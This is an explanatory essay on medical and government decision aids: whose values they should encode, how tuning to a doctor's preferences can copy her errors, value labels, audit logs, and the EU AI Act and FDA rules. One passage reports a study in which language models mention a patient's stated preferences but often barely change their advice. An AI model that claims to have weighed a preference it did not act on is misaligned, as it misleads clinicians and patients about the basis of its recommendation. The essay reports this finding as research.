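| The aid gives evidence but no recommendation | Automation bias, and confirmation bias if she reads both sides | The aid plays down evidence that she usually ignores |

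The last problem could arise in Le and colleagues' model, which accounts for users giving some findings more weight than others. A doctor may sensibly ignore dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. An aid that learned these weights from her decisions might also learn to discount a symptom she wrongly ignores.

Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI also does not help to determine what the people affected care about. Even the list of likely diagnoses needs a cut-off, which depends on the user's values. A doctor who dreads missing a melanoma might want to see it listed at a probability of 2%.

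What the doctor records also matters. Dr Lind and the aid fitted to her past choices would both withhold treatment from a young patient whose true risk is 15%. Comparing only their decisions would hide the mistake, but a record of her risk estimate would show the gap between her 7.5% and the aid's 15%.

A safer design would first ask Dr Lind for a risk estimate, have the model make its own without seeing her answer or profile, and then apply her stated threshold. With her threshold of 10%, it would recommend treatment and show that the disagreement was about the risk. None of these experiments tested that combination.

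If a developer later updated the aid, her recorded estimates would also help the developer separate her beliefs from her values. Decisions she made after seeing recommendations would be a poorer guide to her values, because the recommendations might already have shifted her threshold.

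## Who may set an aid's values

An aid that keeps values separate from factual estimates still needs a source for those values, and the user is only one possibility. They could also come from the patient or citizen who lives with the decision, the institution that pays for it, the law that limits it, or the developer who chooses the aid's default settings.

### McDougall's case for the patient

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that medical AI should be "value-flexible", meaning able to rank treatments by each patient's priorities. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival and sorted them into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid gruelling side effects would get a list built on someone else's priority, and both the patient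 and the oncologist might not notice. McDougall feared that this would bring back paternalism. She thought patients' values should shape the ranking itself, and that letting patients react to a finished list was not enough.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that she had confused advice with decisions. DataEthics.eu quotes him as saying that respecting patients' autonomy requires involving them in the decision but not in the evidence-based advice.

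His reply works for a table of survival rates and side effects, which are the same whatever the patient wants, but not for a ranking, because someone has to decide which outcomes matter before the evidence can put treatments in order. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, partly concede this. They class Watson as decision support but point out that it does this by producing its own list of recommendations. In practice, a hospital could give Watson anything from a minor role to full control.

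Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose testing the effect on patients by measuring value-congruence, the match between a patient's values and the treatment chosen. The idea comes from research on aids designed for patients. McDougall's worry would prove right if patients treated with Watson's help received treatments that matched their values less well. Researchers would need to ask about those values before the consultation, since people may later adjust their stated priorities to suit the treatment they got.

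### When the doctor's values are the wrong ones

Fitting an aid to the doctor can defeat McDougall's aim even if the doctor reasons perfectly. Suppose Dr Lind has stopped underestimating risk in young patients and correctly puts Mr Hale's chance of a clot at 15%. Her threshold for treatment is 10%, so her aid recommends treating him. But Mr Hale once nursed a friend through a severe haemorrhage and dreads having one. He thinks treating a real clot does only three times as much good as a needless treatment does harm, which makes his threshold 25%. By his weights, treating 100 patients like him would do 45 units of good and 85 of harm.

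A standard aid might have given different advice from Dr Lind's, and so given her a reason to ask Mr Hale what he wanted. Her fitted aid gives the same advice she does, so Mr Hale hears it from both a doctor and a computer, and in both cases the advice is based on the doctor's priorities. If Dr Moss, whose threshold is 20%, had been on duty, Mr Hale would have heard the opposite advice.

*Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) recommends that the doctor apply the patient's values. That seems right for Mr Hale, who is awake and can explain what he fears.

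There is a stronger case for using the doctor's own values when the patient is unconscious and nobody knows what he would want. The doctor's values are also hard to avoid when patients compete for treatment. Several casualties may each want to be treated first, so their preferences can't determine the order, and the medic is responsible for the result. Patients' stated preferences can also rest on factual mistakes. If Mr Hale believes that blood thinners cause serious bleeding in half the people who take them, Dr Lind should correct him before anyone enters his threshold into the software.

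### Hospitals, insurers and developers

An institution can offer consistency. If a hospital sets the default threshold, two similar patients get the same starting advice whichever doctor they see, and the hospital can publish and defend the threshold. Shared resources, such as intensive care beds, need a common rule anyway.

The argument fails when the institution profits from one of the answers. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal NEJM AI led by Isaac Kohane of the Human Values Project, describes a hypothetical 60-year-old man with lower back pain. The aid at a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while an insurer's aid recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, which makes the financial motive hard to spot. Kohane told a conference that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could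 redirect billions of dollars, according to Harvard Magazine. The magazine also reports a 2023 class action that accused UnitedHealthcare of denying claims with a flawed algorithm.

Developers can't avoid setting some values, since an aid that nobody has adjusted still has a cut-off. They can also test a setting on thousands of cases before it affects a patient, and block settings that no user should have. But they may know little about the hospitals that will use the aid. IBM developed Watson with oncologists at one New York cancer centre. In an early study in Thailand, local oncologists chose a treatment that Watson also recommended or listed for consideration in 83% of cases. The disagreements arose partly because the Thai doctors preferred non-US guidelines for some cancers.

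Di Nucci and colleagues also note that IBM used Watson's agreement with doctors as a selling point. An aid fitted separately to each doctor would score higher still by that measure, even if it had copied all of the doctors' mistakes.

### What an official may decide

An official has a weaker claim than a doctor to set an aid's values, because the people affected usually can't refuse her decision or go to someone else. But their own preferences can't simply replace hers, because a person suspected of benefit fraud would presumably prefer not to be investigated, however high the risk of fraud.

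The law is the most legitimate source for an aid's values because elected representatives made it and it applies to everyone. But it often leaves trade-offs vague. A statute might require officials to prevent fraud and avoid burdening honest claimants without specifying how many needless investigations are acceptable for each fraud detected.

Letting each official fill that gap would treat people unequally. Suppose 1,000 claims each have a 10% risk of fraud. An official with a threshold of 5% would investigate all of them, and a colleague with a threshold of 20% would investigate none. Dr Lind could justify treating two patients differently because they wanted different things, but these claimants would be treated differently only because different officials handled their files. The agency should set one threshold and publish it.

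Officials still need discretion for circumstances that a general rule didn't foresee. For example, an official might postpone a check on a claimant whose husband has just died, and record the reason. A personal setting in the aid is closer to a policy than to a judgement about one person, because it changes the advice in every later case. An individual official usually has no authority to make policy.

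Equal treatment also rules out some settings. A Virginia court, for example, could let its aid copy judges' leniency towards young defendants, where the law permits this, but not their leniency towards white defendants. The court would also have to check settings such as neighbourhood or previous arrests, which can have much the same effect as a setting for race.

Privately tuning a decision aid is a poor way for an official to object to a law, even when the law is unjust or out of date, because citizens can't appeal against a setting that nobody has disclosed.

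### Letting users set values but not facts

One possible rule is that users may change the threshold, which can change the recommendation, but not the risk estimate. The software would estimate the risk without access to the doctor's threshold or profile, and then show the estimate and the threshold. For Mr Hale, the screen might show "risk 15%, threshold 25%, treatment not recommended".

Dr Lind could still dispute the estimate by entering her own figure beside it and giving a reason, such as a symptom missing from the record. Someone could later check which figure was more accurate.

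The rule has an obvious gap, because a threshold depends partly on facts about how well treatment works and how often it does harm. It also has less obvious gaps, because the choices developers make before the aid produces any estimate can mix facts with values.

The first is **which outcome to predict**. In their study of bail, Angelova and colleagues counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. The table shows two invented defendants, for whom the two kinds of misconduct are assumed to be independent.

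| | Misses a court date | Arrested for violence | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 30% | 2% | 31% |
| Defendant B | 10% | 12% | 21% |

A judge who worries mainly about violence would consider Defendant B more dangerous. But if she sees only the combined score, no threshold will let her detain B and release A, because the developer has treated a missed court date as equal to a violent crime. Separate predictions for violent crime and missed court dates would solve this, though the judge would then have to weigh them against each other within legal limits.

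**Labels** cause a similar problem. A label is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test an aid. Suppose they labelled every visible clot as an embolism, including tiny ones that Dr Lind would leave alone. The aid might report a 15% risk when the chance of a clot she would treat was 9%. She chose her 10% threshold with dangerous clots in mind, so it would produce the wrong advice even though the aid had predicted its labels accurately.

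**The choice of evidence** can also bring a user's beliefs back into an aid. Hospitals could customise Watson with local guidelines, but a guideline reflects its writers' priorities and their view of which trials to trust. If each doctor could pick the guideline, she could change the aid's factual claims without editing its risk estimate.

The rule would still stop Dr Lind's old habit of halving young patients' risk from passing directly into the aid. The hospital or agency, not individual users, should choose the other outcomes, labels and evidence. It should do so openly, with advice from people who will be affected.

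### Value labels

Kohane's NEJM AI paper proposes a label called Values In the Model, which would disclose an aid's priorities somewhat as a nutrition label lists ingredients. The University of Minnesota Consortium's notice about the paper, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, gives cost savings, patient autonomy and aggressive treatment as examples.

Testers would give the aid a large set of clinical dilemmas and compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. In one dilemma, a young woman with anorexia and heart complications refuses food supplements, and the question is whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53% between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another. The developer would have to disclose any viewpoint it had deliberately built in.

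In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) collected some of the first data for such labels. He gave four language models two cases based on the notes of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient had cancer and the other had chest discomfort. In some versions the patient stated a preference, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

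| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 63% |

Every response from all four models mentioned the patient's preference, but the recommendations often changed little. A doctor therefore shouldn't take a phrase such as "given your wish to avoid side effects" as proof that the wish affected the advice. Small changes are not always a fault, though, since some patients have only one sensible treatment whatever they prefer.

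GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, and Basu concludes that a label would need separate figures for each area of medicine. But the study used only one patient per area and ran each question once, so the difference might equally reflect those two patients. The study shows how testers could fill in a label, but it is too small to supply the figures. The models also now have successors, and each update would need a new test.

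A label based on an aid's original settings becomes inaccurate once a doctor changes them. The label for an adjustable aid should therefore give the default and the range of permitted settings, and the screen should show the setting in use and who chose it.

### Showing the advice under other values

An aid can also show how its recommendation would change if the values were different. If the threshold is visible, this takes one line. Mr Hale's screen could show that the aid would recommend treatment at any threshold below 15%. He and Dr Lind would then see that their disagreement affects the recommendation. A patient with a 60% risk would see that the same disagreement hardly matters in their case.

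This is harder with a language model that gives advice in prose. Basu asked GPT-5.2 to describe how its recommendation would change under opposite values. Its advice then responded slightly more to patients' preferences, by about a quarter of a point, but moved in the expected direction no more often. Its advice moved in the expected direction more often when Basu told it either to score each treatment against several criteria or to disclose its own leanings before and after reading the patient's preferences. But the improvement was from four of eight conditions to five, in a single case, and could easily be chance. Asking the model to list the patient's values first made its advice slightly less responsive.

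Running the case again with the opposite preference would be safer than asking the model what it would have said. The doctor could then compare two actual recommendations. If they were identical, she would know that the stated preference had made no difference.

### Logs and audits

A log of changed settings should record who made each change, when and why, the old and new values, and whether a case was open at the time. If Dr Lind raises her threshold from 10% to 16% before seeing any patients, she may have reconsidered her priorities. If she raises it just after the aid reports a 15% risk and recommends a treatment she didn't want to give, she may be adjusting the aid to get the recommendation she wanted.

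A doctor who changes an aid's values late may have just learned that the patient dreads bleeding, so a late change shouldn't count as misconduct by itself. Hospitals could store patients' thresholds separately from doctors' defaults, which would make it easier to tell whether a change reflects the patient's values or the doctor's. A log that managers used mainly to punish people might discourage doctors from adjusting the aid when a patient needed it.

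An auditor can test whether tuning has changed only the values. Suppose a hospital reruns old cases after a doctor lowers her risk threshold from 15% to 10%. The advice should change only for patients whose risk lies between those figures. If it also changes for a patient with a 4% risk, something else has changed. If the aid is a language model, the auditor should also compare its risk estimates with and without the doctor's profile. Any consistent difference would mean that her profile was affecting the model's factual estimates as well as the values it applies.

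The doctor's behaviour needs a separate audit. If she overruled the aid in 20 of every 100 cases before tuning and 8 afterwards, the aid may suit her better or she may have stopped checking it. Practice cases with errors planted in the aid's advice could help to show which. If she caught 12 of 20 errors before tuning and only 6 of 20 afterwards, she is probably checking less. Patients and workloads also change over time, so a hospital would learn more by letting a randomly chosen half of its doctors tune their aids first. It could use value-congruence to check whether treatments matched the priorities of those doctors' patients.

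Public bodies also need to know whether new settings affect some groups more than others, which may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) recognises that organisations using an AI system can introduce bias, as well as the companies supplying it. It extends to these organisations a legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. It cites risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems whose bias can shut people out of services.

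### The rules in late 2026

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the EU's main rule on human oversight, has not yet taken effect. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rule to these dates. It also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety rules give equal protection, so the duties on medical software may still change.

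Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly if it provides recommendations.

The article does not cover users who tune an aid to their own values, and its protections fit that situation poorly. Dr Lind is free to overrule an aid that has copied her mistake, but she has no reason to, because it recommends what she already thinks. The article mentions automation bias but not confirmation bias.

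Even the duties it contains may be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that effective oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can confirm that an aid has an override button, but would find it much harder to check that users stay alert to their own over-reliance. The paper adds that several countries outside the EU, such as Argentina and South Africa, already have looser rules that require a person to take part in decisions made with AI.

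In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains which software escapes this. To be exempt, an aid must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
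3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA discusses automation bias under the last criterion. In its view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet that criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. An aid for emergency triage or a suspected embolism would therefore probably remain a regulated device.

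The FDA has loosened its guidance on aids that show a probability. Under the 2022 version, it treated a risk score for a specific disease as a reason to regulate the software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that a version issued on 6 January dropped that position and gave examples of risk scores that the FDA would choose not to regulate. The later version keeps such examples, including a long-term estimate of heart risk. This removes an obstacle to the display that Birch and colleagues favour, at least for decisions that aren't urgent. But Gonzalez and Newberger, who are lawyers, warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

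The FDA also won't enforce device rules against some aids that give a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. That condition seems to exclude many fitted aids, because if the advice changes when a doctor moves her threshold within a reasonable range, more than one option is presumably appropriate. A ranked list of treatments might still qualify for the ordinary exemption, even if the doctor's preferences determined the order.

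The FDA's guidance accepts preferences as an input. Its examples include order sets tailored to "clinician preference", treatment plans that take account of patient preferences, and alerts for test results outside a range that a laboratory or clinician has chosen. But none of the four criteria addresses users who adjust an aid's values. The FDA recommends that developers explain an aid's inputs, methods, data and validation, but its recommended disclosures don't include the settings a user has changed.
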